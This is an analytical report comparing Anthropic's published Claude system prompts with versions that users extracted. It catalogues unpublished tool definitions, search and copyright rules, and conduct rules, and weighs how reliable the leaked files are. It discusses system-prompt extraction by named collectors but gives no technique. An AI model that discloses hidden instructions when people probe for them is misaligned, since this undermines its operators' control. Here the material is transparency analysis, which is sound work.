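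The two texts differ in length by roughly 17,000 words. Patsakis and colleagues describe all of these as tool and protocol material, but according to their own classifier, tools account for only about two-thirds of them, and more than 5,000 are about neither tools nor safety. In the corpus as a whole, the remaining categories are formatting, memory, identity, legal matters, defences against instructions planted in outside text, and a catch-all.

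### How well the figures hold up

The word counts need no judgement about meaning, but the category shares depend on a simple program that labels each block of text. To test the program, Patsakis and colleagues sampled 48 blocks, six from each category it had assigned, and found that 35 of the labels (73%) were correct. In each of the two categories that matter most here, tools and safety, four of the six labels were correct. With so few blocks, the true rate for either category could plausibly be from about 30% to 90%.

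The researchers also automated the check by scoring the blocks with keywords, and they acknowledge that this isn't independent human coding. A classifier and a checker that both rely on vocabulary can make the same mistake, such as treating a rule about dangerous search results as tool text because it mentions searching. The classifier also assigns every block to a single category, so a safety rule inside a long paragraph on web search counts as tool text.

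The reversal between safety and tools would hold even with fairly large labelling errors. If a third of the words labelled as tool text in the extracted prompts were mislabelled, as four correct out of six implies, and all of them were really about safety, tool text would make up 38% of the extracted prompts, still more than safety text at 28%.

The growth in safety text is much less certain. If a third of the words labeled as safety text in the extracted prompts are mislabeled, and none in the published prompts are, the extracted figure drops from 1,800 to 1,200, close to the published 1,060. But any safety rules inside paragraphs about tools would raise the true figure. Containment gives some independent support for a weaker claim. Four of the extractions contain most of the published wording, so the safety text probably doesn't shrink much, however the classifier labels the rest.

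The program also labeled about 530 words in the published prompts as being about tools, which is a little odd because those prompts leave out the tool instructions. Some of these words could really be about tools, such as the passage on tool_search in the Opus 4.7 prompt. Others may be product information that resembles technical instructions because it mentions Claude Code or the API.

The length ratios depend on the extracted files, which nobody has verified beyond the part that matches Anthropic's text. Patsakis and colleagues don't report whether each file includes full tool definitions. Their Opus 4.6 file gives the lowest ratio in the table, 5.0, but Lin and colleagues have two files for that model, and the fuller one is more than twice as long as the other. The apparent growth from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 may therefore partly reflect what collectors saved. The mean ratio of 6.6 applies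 only to these five files, not to Anthropic's prompts in general.

The five pairs are not independent tests, because they all come from one company and from models released within about four months, and Anthropic reuses much of the wording from one prompt to the next. The researchers found no comparable archive from another company in the four collections, and they don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere.

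Patsakis and colleagues write that their archive of published prompts runs from 12 July 2024 to 28 May 2026, yet one of their five pairs is for Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. The range ends on the day Anthropic launched Opus 4.8 and probably covers only the prompts in the paper's two dated series, 12 for Sonnet models and 9 for Opus models. Those series account for 21 of the 31 published files, and Fable 5 belongs to neither. The researchers collected their files after Fable 5's release, so they could have had its published prompt.

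Other explanations are possible. An entry's date may not be the day it appeared. Anthropic's first prompts, for example, were dated July but went online in late August. Someone may also have filed an extracted Fable 5 text as an official one, in which case its 88% containment would come from comparing two extractions. The paper identifies the exact version of the repository it used, so a reader can open the file there and compare it with Anthropic's page. Until someone does, the Fable 5 row deserves slightly less trust than the three Opus rows.

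### Why Sonnet 4.6 scores so low

The 38% containment for Sonnet 4.6 is lower than RooCode's score against Cline, a different product. The published prompt has 2,882 words, so about 1,780 of its sequences are missing from the extraction. A gap that large would require either one isolated change in every eight words or the loss of more than half the text. Patsakis and colleagues don't explain it, and they couldn't have considered Anthropic's statement about unpublished versions because it appeared after their paper.

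Each of the plausible causes would leave different traces:

| Possible cause | What a word-by-word comparison would show | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The extraction is from another revision | Coherent differences on several topics | Score the file against every dated entry for Sonnet 4.6 |
| The chat ran on an unpublished core prompt | Coherent differences that fit no dated entry | Extract again with search off, then with search on |
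| The file is from another model | Another model's name or knowledge cutoff | Score the file against that model's published prompt |
| Claude skipped or reworded passages | Gaps, or the same rules in looser wording | Repeat the extraction in new chats with the same settings |
| The files have different formatting | The same words, with breaks at joins and marks | Strip the formatting from both and score them again |

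There is weak evidence that the extracted prompt came from Opus 4.6 instead of Sonnet 4.6. An unsigned documentation page, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, lists a knowledge cutoff of May 2025 for the extracted prompt, the same cutoff Willison listed for Opus 4.6. But the page also describes the two models' prompts as nearly identical. If they are, an Opus 4.6 extraction should score well against the published Sonnet 4.6 text too, so a wrong label wouldn't explain the 38% score by itself. The page may also be wrong about the date.

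Formatting probably isn't the whole explanation either. Run-together paragraphs would have to break the text at more than 350 places, and a prompt of this length is likely to have far fewer paragraphs than that. The other four pairs went through the same procedure and scored at least 76%, so the fault would have to be specific to this pair. That is possible, because the corpus has at least two extracted Sonnet 4.6 files, one labelled "raw", and the researchers don't specify which they used. Scoring both would be the easiest test.

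A different revision or an unpublished core prompt fits the size of the gap better, because either could replace whole sections at once. A change confined to search would probably be too small, since the search passages that differed between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in the October 2025 prompts ran to only a few sentences. To bring containment down to 38%, an unpublished version would have to differ from the published one on many subjects besides search, and the four other pairs show no sign of such a large difference. Another revision is therefore the better first guess, and it can easily be checked against Anthropic's dated entries.

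## What the unpublished instructions say

Patsakis and colleagues found roughly 17,000 extra words in the average extracted prompt, but a word count doesn't show what those words contain. They could all be lists of programming libraries, or they could include rules on what Claude may tell people. Anyone judging Anthropic's decision to leave them out needs to read and sort the missing text.

### Three kinds of omitted text

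Technical descriptions give a tool's name, inputs and limitations. Usage guidance helps Claude use a feature well, for example by explaining when a question is worth a web search. Conduct rules limit what Claude may say or do, even where the tool would work without them.

Passages fall into three types, according to what would happen if Anthropic deleted them. If a feature would break, the passage is a technical description. If Claude's answers would get slower, longer or less accurate, it is usage guidance. If Claude would start providing content or disclosing information it now withholds, it is a conduct rule. A passage's position in the prompt doesn't affect its type, and one paragraph can contain all three.

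Omitting a conduct rule matters more than omitting any other kind of instruction, mainly because users can't easily discover conduct rules themselves. A user can see when a program in an artifact has crashed, but one who asks for a summary and gets two sentences can't tell whether Claude was being brief, found little to summarise or was following a rule. Conduct rules also settle conflicts between the user and somebody else, such as a songwriter or Anthropic itself, and users have a fair claim to know how. And because the published prompt consists largely of conduct rules, readers can easily assume it contains all of them, whereas they wouldn't expect it to contain all the programming instructions.

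*Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) called the missing tool descriptions "arguably an even more important piece of documentation" for people who want to get the most out of the app. That ranking is reasonable for those users, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether an omission could mislead anyone.

The ranking has exceptions. Some conduct rules are trivial, such as the one against thanking the user for search results, which the user didn't supply, and some technical descriptions are revealing. Willison noticed that Claude 4's long search instructions omit the search engine's name. But in an extraction from early May 2025, which the technology blogger Drew Breunig analyzed, the formal definition of the search tool is titled "BraveSearchParams". That suggests Claude's searches went through Brave, a separate company, which some users would want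 to know.

### The Claude 4 comparison of May 2025

Willison posted the fullest public comparison on 25 May 2025. He read Anthropic's published prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, then a text that Pliny the Liberator had extracted a few days earlier. The two published prompts differed only in the lines about the model and in one full stop, so an extraction from either model was enough for the comparison.

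Pliny posted the first version of his text, *Claude_4.txt*, under his GitHub account name (elder-plinius, 2025). It comes from Sonnet 4 and has the date 22 May 2025 where the published template has a placeholder. It begins with the core prompt, then covers thinking, web search, citations, artifacts, a tool for running code, and styles. It contains no formal tool definitions, so nearly everything beyond the core is prose written for Claude.

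Willison evidently worked from a fuller copy, since he quotes passages missing from the first version, including the "Let It Go" example and some closing reminders about copyright. He also lists a question about the latest news among those Claude should never search for, an item that is absent from the first version and would contradict the rules around it. Rules that recur throughout the text therefore deserve more trust than single lines.

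Willison wrote that the extraction starts with the same material as the published prompt, which is nearly right, but one important passage differs. Under the published prompt, Claude tells users that it can't know about events after January 2025, and it neither agrees with nor denies claims about them. In the extraction, Claude looks such events up, without asking permission if the question is about current news. Someone relying on the release notes would have expected Claude to stay neutral about an election result from April 2025, when with search on it was supposed to check. If the extraction is faithful, Anthropic was already using a different core prompt for chats with search on, long before its index page mentioned other versions.

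### Thinking blocks, the voice-note line and styles

A thinking block is a passage in which the model reasons before it answers. Claude 4 could also reason between uses of a tool, which Anthropic calls interleaved thinking. The extraction has a setting that turns on interleaved thinking, a maximum length of 16,000 (presumably tokens), and advice to lean towards thinking again whenever a tool returns a result. The published prompt leaves out both the technical settings and the usage advice, but neither restricts what Claude may tell anyone.

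The voice-note line tells Claude never to use "voice_note" blocks, even if earlier messages contain them. Willison wasn't sure what these were but guessed that they might hold transcribed recordings from the mobile app. If so, the line probably stops Claude from imitating a format that only the app should produce, which makes it a technical description despite the stern wording. Users lose almost nothing by not seeing it. The same sentence still opens *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), an unverified text for Fable 5 that a user posted, dated 9 June 2026.

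Styles are ways of writing that a user can choose in the app, such as Concise or Formal, or define for themselves. When someone picks one, the app sends Claude a separate text describing it, which the user can't see. If the user then asks for something that conflicts with the style, such as longer answers while Concise is on, Claude should follow the latest request. If the user seems frustrated, Claude should explain that a style is active and that they can change it. Most of this is usage guidance, but the block ends with a conduct rule against mentioning these instructions unless they are directly relevant. The extraction also lacks the texts of the preset styles, so even the fullest version of this prompt is incomplete.

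### Artifacts and the analysis tool

The artifact instructions contain all three kinds of text. The technical descriptions include a ban on browser storage, which lets web pages save data on the user's computer. Artifacts don't support it, so Claude has to keep all data in temporary memory, and a to-do list made as an artifact won't save its entries. The instructions also limit Claude to an old release of Three.js, a 3D graphics library, so it must avoid a capsule shape added in a later release.

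None of this is in the published prompt. Willison said such restrictions were among his reasons for moving code from Claude to his own website. But Anthropic wasn't trying to hide them. If a user asks for browser storage, Claude is instructed to explain that it won't work and suggest alternatives, including copying the code elsewhere.

The usage guidance covers when to make an artifact and how it should look. Claude should always put creative writing in an artifact, along with other substantial text of more than 20 lines or 1,500 characters. For visual work, it should prefer bold choices to safe ones and treat static designs as the exception. The list of trends to consider includes dark modes, gradients and small animations. These instructions are a likely cause of the similarity among Claude's web pages.

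Under the unpublished instructions, Claude also must not produce artifacts that would be highly hazardous to human health if misused, but it should put into an artifact whatever it would be willing to write as ordinary text. Readers miss little by not seeing this rule in the published prompt, which already has rules on weapons and malicious code.

Willison didn't discuss the analysis tool, which let Claude run JavaScript in the user's browser. The instructions for it, in the file that elder-plinius posted, concern accuracy. Claude should use the tool only for hard calculations and for analysing large data files, such as spreadsheets with more than 100 rows. Calculations with numbers of up to five digits don't count as hard, and one of the examples that Claude should work out unaided is 4,847 times 3,291. Language models make arithmetic mistakes, and a user who knows that Claude has a calculator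 will probably assume that it uses it. The stated reason for the limit is that the tool slows replies considerably. A user who knew about this usage guidance could have asked Claude to check a calculation with the tool.

### How much Claude searches

Much of the search section, which runs to 6,471 tokens, is a procedure for deciding how much work a question deserves:

| Type of question | What Claude should do | Example in the extraction |
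|---|---|---|
| Stable facts and general knowledge | Answer without searching | The capital of France |
| Facts that change yearly or more slowly | Answer, then offer to search | City populations |
| One fact that changes quickly | Search once | The winner of yesterday's game |
| Comparisons and research | Make 2 to 20 tool calls | A market entry plan for Southeast Asia |

A tool call can also open a web page or search the user's email, so 20 calls aren't necessarily 20 searches. Within the research category, Claude should make two to four calls for a simple comparison, five to nine to analyse several sources, and ten or more for a report. If a complex question includes "deep dive", "comprehensive" or "analyze", Claude should make at least five calls. In the most demanding cases, it should stop at about 15 and write the answer.

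This usage guidance is the best example of what Willison meant when he called these prompts a missing manual. A user of Claude 4 could have got a more thorough answer by adding a word to the question, but could not have learned this from the release notes. The guidance also limits Claude to the minimum number of tools it needs, which makes replies faster and presumably also saves Anthropic money.

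### Conduct rules in the search section

The search section also has conduct rules on subjects other than copyright, most of which Willison left out of his article. One line gives the user's location as "NL", presumably the Netherlands. Claude is supposed to use this for questions that depend on location, but without phrases like "based on your location data". Anthropic may have wanted less awkward prose, but a user in Utrecht who asked about the weather could get a local forecast without learning that the app had given Claude their location. The published prompt doesn't mention location.

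Another rule protects third parties. If someone asks Claude to search for the identity of a person in a picture, Claude must not put the person's name in the search query.

The rules on harmful sources are much broader. Claude must not search for, reference or cite sources that clearly promote hate speech, racism, violence or discrimination. It must not help anyone find extremist messaging platforms, even someone who says their purpose is legitimate. For violent ideologies, it should rely on reputable news, academic or educational sources instead of the extremists' own websites. It must also avoid archived copies of harmful material on sites such as the Internet Archive, "even if for factual purposes". These requirements override anything the user says.

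There are good arguments for such rules, but they would affect people with ordinary reasons to ask, such as a historian who wanted Claude to find the original text of a manifesto or a journalist checking what an extremist group had posted. According to the published prompt, Claude can discuss virtually any topic factually and objectively. That doesn't strictly contradict a restriction on sources, since Claude could still discuss the manifesto using a scholar's account of it. But a historian who had read only the published sentence would reasonably expect more help than Claude was supposed to give.

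### The copyright rules

Copyright takes up more of Willison's article than any other subject in the search section. The warnings begin near the top of the section and recur until the end, and he decided to quote all of them. The main rules are:

| Subject | What Claude must do |
|---|---|
| Direct quotation | Use at most one quotation per response, of fewer than 15 words |
| Song lyrics | Never reproduce them, whether exactly, approximately or in encoded form |
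| Summaries | Never write a "displacive" summary of 30 words or more |
| Questions about fair use | Give a general definition but no verdict |
| Accusations of infringement | Never apologise or admit to it |

The quotation limit applies to the whole response, so an answer that drew on 20 web pages could contain only one quotation, of at most 14 words. Two other lines in the same section are looser. One forbids copying chunks of 20 words or more, and the other permits "very short quotes", in the plural. The text alone doesn't show which limit Claude followed. Under any of these limits, a student who asked for the exact wording of a key paragraph on a web page would get only a fragment, and the release notes had no rule that explained why.

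The lyrics ban has no exceptions. Many of the other rules refer to copyrighted material, but this one covers lyrics in any form, so as worded it applies even to a nineteenth-century carol. Under the rule, Claude should decline requests for lyrics and offer facts about the song instead. The ban also covers artifacts, which is why the parent in the "Let It Go" example gets an original poem. Anthropic's published prompts had no such rule until September 2026.

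The limit on summaries is the hardest to interpret. The extraction doesn't include a definition of "displacive", but the word presumably describes a summary so full that people would read it instead of the original. It isn't clear whether the 30-word limit applies to every summary or only to those that could replace their source. If it applies to every summary, Claude could hardly summarise a long article, because 30 words is about two sentences. Either way, summaries must be much shorter than the original and substantially different from it, and Claude must not piece together a copyrighted text from several sources. Many people use chatbots to summarise things, so the summary limit probably affected more users than the ban on lyrics.

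One instruction covers fair use, the doctrine in US law that allows some copying without permission. If a user asks whether a quotation or summary is fair use, Claude should define the term in general and explain that it isn't a lawyer and can't decide the matter. That is sensible, since the answer often depends on facts that Claude doesn't have. Under the next instruction, Claude must "Never apologize or admit to any copyright infringement even if accused by the user", again on the grounds that it is not a lawyer.

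That reason doesn't fully justify the rule. Someone who isn't qualified to say that an act was infringement isn't qualified to say that it wasn't, yet the rule forbids only the admission. The line on fair use partly makes up for this, because it stops Claude from declaring its output lawful. The rule could also have an innocent explanation, since chatbots tend to agree with people who press them, and a false confession would mislead the user as well as embarrass Anthropic. But legal uncertainty can't justify the ban on apologies, because a person can be sorry for copying too much without deciding whether it broke the law. The rule looks designed at least partly to protect Anthropic, which makes it the omission in the Claude 4 comparison that users most clearly had reason to care about.

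These are conduct rules, though a quick reader or a simple classifier might file them all under tools because of their placement. Deleting them would change how Claude uses the pages the search tool returns, but not which pages it returns. Some of the rules also apply well beyond search. The ban on lyrics covers those Claude remembers from training, and search results are only one of the cases it mentions. Claude must also follow the copyright rules regardless of what the user says, whereas a user could override most of the usage guidance, for example by asking for more searches.

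It makes sense to put the rules in the search instructions because a search brings the text of other people's web pages into Claude's context, and a model can copy a passage from its context much more easily than it can recall one from training. But if the app added those instructions only when search was on, as it probably did, a user who turned search off would also have removed the written ban on lyrics. Claude might still have refused to reproduce lyrics because of its training.

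Copyright is a prominent theme in these prompts. Across all 407 prompts in their study, Patsakis and colleagues found 121 lines about copyright and intellectual property that used emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL", compared with 56 about harmful content. They also counted 4,569 uses of legal terms in 97 files from Anthropic, compared with 681 in 113 files from OpenAI. This gap is partly due to the length of Anthropic's prompts and to the collections holding many versions with the same passages. Even so, it is large enough to suggest that Anthropic gives Claude unusually detailed instructions on legal matters.

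### Breunig's breakdown of the Claude 3.7 prompt

The Claude 4 file has no formal tool definitions, but the extraction that Breunig analysed includes them and so shows how much room they take up. Ásgeir Thor Johnson obtained it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the beginning of May 2025, about two weeks before Claude 4 came out. Breunig counted 16,739 words (110 kilobytes) in it, and gave 2,218 words for the prompt of OpenAI's o4-mini in ChatGPT.

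The largest part of the Claude prompt defines 14 tools. The definition of one tool, which searches the user's Google Drive, has a description of more than 1,700 words, about a tenth of the prompt. Separate instructions on citations, artifacts and search follow the definitions, then five standalone lines about Google's services, and finally the general section on Claude's behavior. Breunig estimates that nearly 80% of the prompt is about tools, which leaves roughly 3,400 words for everything else.

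Breunig's explanation for why so many tool instructions sit outside the definitions was that programmers like to keep separate concerns apart. He believes the definitions come through MCP, a standard Anthropic devised for connecting models to outside tools. Many programs can use such a definition, while the loose instructions apply only to Claude's chat app. This is inferred from the text, but it is plausible and would explain why the copyright rules aren't part of the search tool's definition. A limit of 15 words is Anthropic's policy for its own app, and another company using the same search tool might want a different limit.

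The definitions hold more than technical descriptions. The Google Drive tool's description is 1,700 words long, far more than anyone needs to give a tool's name and inputs, and much of it is probably usage guidance. The loose lines are mixed as well. In one of them, Claude must not assume that it knows someone's email address from their first name, since colleagues can share a name, and should ask the user to confirm it. That is usage guidance, but it may also prevent a private message from reaching the wrong person. Breunig's 80% therefore measures how much of the prompt is about tools, not how much is harmless technical detail.

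In a later piece on Claude 4, which O'Reilly published together with the first, Breunig put the length of the whole prompt at about 23,000 tokens, which would make the search instructions Willison measured more than a quarter of it. Breunig also found that Anthropic had changed when Claude should search. Claude 3.7 was instructed to offer a search if one might help but wasn't obviously necessary, while Claude 4 was instructed to search immediately for anything time-sensitive. Any user with search on could notice the difference, but both rules were in the unpublished parts of the prompts.

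### The same kinds of text in 2026

In September 2026, Willison had an exchange with Claude Fable 5.1 about the tool for ending conversations, which had disappeared from the published prompt. Fable 5.1's answers included a conduct rule that was also missing from that prompt. The published prompt for Fable 5 had allowed Claude to end a conversation with an abusive user after one warning. Willison reports that Fable 5.1 described a more detailed procedure. If the user asks Claude to end the chat, it first checks that they understand this is permanent. If the user is persistently abusive or harmful, Claude tries several times to redirect the conversation, then gives a clear warning before ending the chat.

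Claude may have some details wrong, but the procedure it described is too specific to be a lucky guess. It also differs from the old published rule, which required only one warning and no attempts at redirection. So an unpublished part of the prompt probably gave Claude new instructions on ending conversations. These are conduct rules, since they govern when Claude may permanently close a user's chat.

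A comparison of two extracted prompts from the same month points to further omissions. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compared the Fable 5.1 text in Johnson's collection with the one for Fable 5. The Fable 5 prompt still scaled searching by task, with one tool call for a single fact, three to five for a medium task and five to ten for deeper research. In Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced the whole paragraph with a general instruction to make as many calls as needed to answer well and no more. Breunig suspects that newer models had been following the numbers too literally. Users who had learned in 2025 to ask for a "deep dive" could not tell from the release notes that Anthropic had removed the rule behind that advice.

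Breunig also found a longer rule on sensitive information and what Claude may store about a user. Income, debts, credit scores, account balances and the amount someone has saved towards a goal count as financial details. The goal itself, rent, mortgage payments and the name of the user's bank don't, so Claude may store them. In the published Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic lists memory among the features that users can switch on but doesn't say what Claude may store. The extracted rule is unverified. If it is genuine, Anthropic has expanded a conduct rule about users' personal data without publishing it.

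Technical descriptions were also still missing. In April 2026, Claude gave Willison 23 tool names, including "recommend_claude_apps". Judging by its name, this tool points users to Anthropic's other products. Users might well want to know when Claude is supposed to use it, which they can't learn from the name.

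## Tracking rules as they enter and leave the published text

Anthropic dates the prompts it publishes, so anyone can compare two of them and see which rules have changed. But Anthropic can also move a rule between the published core prompt and the unpublished text around it, so a change in the published prompt may not be a change in Claude's instructions as a whole. For example, a rule that looks new may have been in the search instructions for a year, and one that disappears may still be in the instructions for a tool.

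### Willison's prompt histories

A diff lists what was added or removed between two versions of a text. Git, a widely used program for tracking changes, stores each version as a dated commit and can produce a diff of any two. Anthropic's archive was an ordinary web page, so in April 2026 Willison had Claude Code turn it into a set of files, with artificial commits dated to match Anthropic's entries.

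In September, Willison had Claude Fable 5.1 build a better version. Each model family, such as Opus or Fable, has a file whose history shows how the prompt changed from one release to the next. Each model also has its own file, with a commit for every time Anthropic revised the prompt without changing the model's version number. All the dates come from Anthropic, so the histories can't show whether a change reached users before or after its listed date.

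Willison also runs a daily program that sends each new diff to GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, which summarises the main changes in a few bullet points. He doesn't use Claude for this because he worries that its own system prompt could influence the summary. Luna also receives the full text of both prompts, with instructions to check whether wording that looks new was already in the old one. This helps it recognise a paragraph that Anthropic has moved within the published prompt, but not one that comes from text Anthropic has never published.

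Readers can also easily misjudge a change if they compare a prompt only with its predecessor in the same family. The Opus 4.6 prompt of February 2026 had Claude avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Anthropic dropped this rule for Opus 4.7, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer had the habit. The rule is also missing from the June prompt for Fable 5, which appears in English in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of that model's page. The Fable 5.1 prompt restores the rule and adds the explanation that such words come off as disingenuous.

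This looks like a new rule in the Fable history, although Anthropic had published it seven months earlier. Similarly, an instruction to keep answers concise and disclaimers brief appears in the Opus 4.7 prompt, is missing from Fable 5's, and returns in Fable 5.1's. Opus 5 came out between the two Fable models, so either rule may have returned in its prompt first.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Willison used his April history to compare the prompts for Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) and Opus 4.7 (16 April) and listed 11 changes. Anthropic had greatly expanded the child-safety section and put it in its own tag, labelled as critical. One of its rules says that Claude must treat every later request in a conversation with extreme caution once it has refused one for child-safety reasons. The section is still in the published Fable 5 prompt. Sankrityayan (2026), in *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System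 Prompt*, also found child-safety rules in an extracted prompt for that model, so this published text probably does reach Claude.

Some of the deletions have simple explanations. The Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, because its training data included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Opus 4.7's knowledge cutoff is January 2026, so Anthropic could safely drop the statement.

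One of the additions may partly be guidance moved from another section. Willison read a new paragraph telling Claude not to ask users to stay once they are ready to stop as an attempt to make Claude less pushy. *Claude Opus 4.7*, an unsigned annotated diff, also marks the paragraph as new but notes that it absorbs some guidance on over-reliance that used to be in the section on wellbeing.

The rule about tool_search is harder to classify. Willison took it as a sign that the chat app now had a way to search for tools. The list of tools Claude gave him did include tool_search, but he believed the list hadn't changed since Opus 4.6. If he was right, the tool was already there and only the published instruction was new.

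Willison's belief is hard to check without an earlier list of tools. Four of the tool names end in a version label, such as "ask_user_input_v0", which suggests that Anthropic revises the tools as well. Willison shared the whole chat, so anyone can compare later answers with the tool descriptions Claude gave him in April.

### The lyrics rule

Willison found a long new passage on copyright the most interesting difference between the Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 prompts. It bars Claude from reproducing song lyrics, poems, or passages from books and articles, even in part. No earlier published prompt had such a rule, so a reader of the archive would conclude that Anthropic introduced it in September 2026.

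But the extracted Claude 4 prompt of May 2025 already had a ban on lyrics in its search instructions. Holo's *Leaked System Prompt Shows How Anthropic Guides Its LLM* (2025) reported one in an earlier extraction, two weeks before Claude 4 came out. The old and new rules differ in scope:

| | Extracted Claude 4 prompt, May 2025 | Published Fable 5.1 prompt, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Search instructions | Core prompt |
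| Lyrics | None, in any form | None, down to a chorus, a hook or the last lines |
| Old songs | No exception | Allowed if published before 1929 and Claude is sure of the date |
| Other texts | One quotation of fewer than 15 words | No poems, and no passages from books or articles |

Apart from the exception for old songs, the new rule is mostly stricter. It also applies to tunes transcribed as notes, and to a song that someone enters line by line while claiming to have written it. After one refusal, Claude should keep turning down smaller or rephrased forms of the same request until the chat ends.

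Anthropic extended the rule to drawings, including those Claude makes with code. Claude must not draw a known character, even in a different pose or style. None of the main copyright rules in the Claude 4 extraction concerned drawings.

An extraction from Fable 5, the immediate predecessor, is a better guide to what changed in September. According to Sankrityayan, the search section of the Fable 5 file in Johnson's collection limits quotations to fewer than 15 words per source and bans lyrics, poems and full paragraphs. BestHub's *Best Practices for Building Long‑Running Claude Fable 5 Agents* also mentions strict copyright limits in a leaked Fable 5 prompt, though it gives the limit as 15 characters, probably a mistake for 15 words. These secondhand descriptions show that the bans on lyrics and poems were probably in place by July, but not which details were new in September. Searching the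 file itself for "1929" would be one way to start checking.

The clearest change is where the ban applies. If the app sends the search instructions only when search is on, Fable 5 had no standing written ban on lyrics in chats with search off. Fable 5.1 has one in at least some of those chats. However, one of the reminders named in the Fable 5 prompt is an "ip_reminder", which seems to refer to intellectual property, so Fable 5 may have received copyright instructions in some chats without search.

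Anthropic added the passage within days of news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing it for training on databases of song lyrics. Willison doubted that this was a coincidence, but he cites no statement from Anthropic. The timing gives his conjecture some support, though the passage also arrived with a new model, when Anthropic would have been revising the prompt anyway. The ban already existed in May 2025, so a lawsuit from 2026 can explain at most why Anthropic widened it or put it in the core prompt.

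### The end_conversation rule

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end chats. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) presented this mainly as part of Anthropic's exploratory work on the possible welfare of AI systems, and reserved it for rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse. The single-warning rule in the published Fable 5 prompt was broader because it applied to any user who became "abusive or unkind".

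The same part of the published Fable 5.1 prompt has a passage on staying helpful and keeping self-respect when a user is rude, and doesn't mention the tool. According to Luna's summary, this passage was "replacing" the earlier procedure. That describes even the published text poorly, because most of the passage was already in the Fable 5 prompt, where Anthropic told Claude in almost the same words to own its mistakes without excessive apology, stay on the problem and maintain its self-respect. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic condensed two paragraphs into one, added that Claude needn't apologise to rude users or become submissive, and removed the sentences about the tool.

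Fable 5.1 nevertheless gave Willison a more detailed procedure and attributed it to a separate block, which is good evidence that Anthropic was still using the procedure.

The model's answer doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the rule in September. The block may have existed since the feature began, and the sentence in the Fable 5 prompt may have been a short duplicate that Anthropic later removed. Fable 5.1 described a procedure that starts with several attempts at redirection, which is closer to the August 2025 announcement than to the single warning in Fable 5's prompt. That resemblance also weakens the model's account as evidence, because Fable 5.1's knowledge runs to June 2026 and it could have learned some of the details in training from public writing about the feature.

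Claude's lists of its tools don't settle the matter either. The list that Willison got in April doesn't include end_conversation, but Claude may not have had the tool in that chat, or may have left it off the list. An extracted Fable 5 prompt that contains the separate block would show that Anthropic had removed a duplicate, whereas several careful extractions without the block would suggest that Anthropic had moved the text.

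### Comparing extracted prompts with each other

Comparing extracted prompts can reveal changes that a diff of the published archive would not show. In June 2025, Breunig compared the extracted prompts for Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 and found them nearly identical, except that all the small fixes he had noticed in the older prompt were gone, including instructions for counting letters and avoiding hackneyed imagery in poems. He concluded that Anthropic had fixed the problems they addressed in training.

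The prompt also had new fixes, such as a rule against opening a reply by praising the user's question. Breunig linked this rule to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become notorious for flattery about a month earlier, too late for Anthropic to change Claude 4's training. His guess about the timing is reasonable, but the prompt includes no reason for the rule. He also found a new ban on working with malicious code, which Anthropic included in the published prompt.

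Other changes were in the unpublished artifact instructions. Anthropic told Claude 3.7 to use artifacts for structured documents with several sections. For Claude 4, it changed this category to content that users would save or follow, such as meal plans and study guides. It also told Claude to use short variable names in code artifacts, which Breunig took as a sign that users were hitting the context length limit.

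In September 2026, Breunig compared the extracted prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found what looks like a real deletion. Under the Fable 5 prompt, Claude was never to thank people merely for reaching out, ask them to keep talking or repeat that it was willing to continue. Luna's summary listed these rules among those missing from the published Fable 5.1 prompt, and Breunig found that they were also missing from the wellbeing section of the extracted one. He suggested, without data, that the rules might have made conversations end too abruptly or, less charitably, reduced how much people used Claude.

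A reader should search the whole prompt before concluding that Anthropic no longer discourages dependence on Claude. The Fable 5 prompt's section on refusals had a related rule against asking users to stay once they are ready to leave, and deleting the paragraph on wellbeing wouldn't remove it.

### Why extracted prompts seem to change ten times as much

Patsakis and colleagues measured how much prompts change from one release to the next. They matched consecutive prompts word by word and counted the words added and removed, a total they call turnover. A replaced word counts twice, so replacing a 500-word passage with 500 new words gives a turnover of 1,000.

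| Series | Average turnover per step |
|---|---|
| Published Sonnet prompts (12 releases) | 1,319 words |
| Published Opus prompts (9 releases) | 1,424 words |
| Extracted Claude prompts from CL4R1T4S | 15,049 words |
| Extracted ChatGPT prompts | 9,632 words |
| Extracted Grok prompts | 1,940 words |

The extracted Claude series covers a similar period to the published ones, but its turnover is more than ten times as high. Patsakis and colleagues treat this as evidence that the record of leaks is unstable, not that Anthropic rewrites its prompts this heavily. They reason that the published series have verified dates and come from the developer, while an extracted file may be partial, reconstructed or modified.

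Extractions from the same model vary a lot. One Fable 5 text, *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)*, only summarizes the definitions of about 20 tools, while another user's *System prompt* supposedly has no condensed sections. Sankrityayan reports a Fable 5 prompt of 3,826 lines and BestHub one of 1,585, while the version on Diffchecker has 207. Much of the difference in line count may come from different line breaks, but some could come from missing text.

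Collectors also change the formatting. In Breunig's comparison, the section on lists begins with a Markdown heading in the Fable 5 file and with a tag in the Fable 5.1 file. Anthropic's published Fable 5 prompt also has a tag there, so the apparent change probably came from whoever edited the Fable 5 file.

The largest step in the extracted Claude series, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, is especially suspicious. The Opus 4.7 file has 16,946 words that the Opus 4.6 file lacks, and Patsakis and colleagues class 10,262 of them as tool and protocol text. Yet Willison believed the list of tools hadn't changed between these versions. The Opus 4.6 file in the matched pair has only 14,190 words, about the length one would expect without full tool definitions. If the Opus 4.7 file includes those definitions, thousands of words that Claude had received all along would count as additions.

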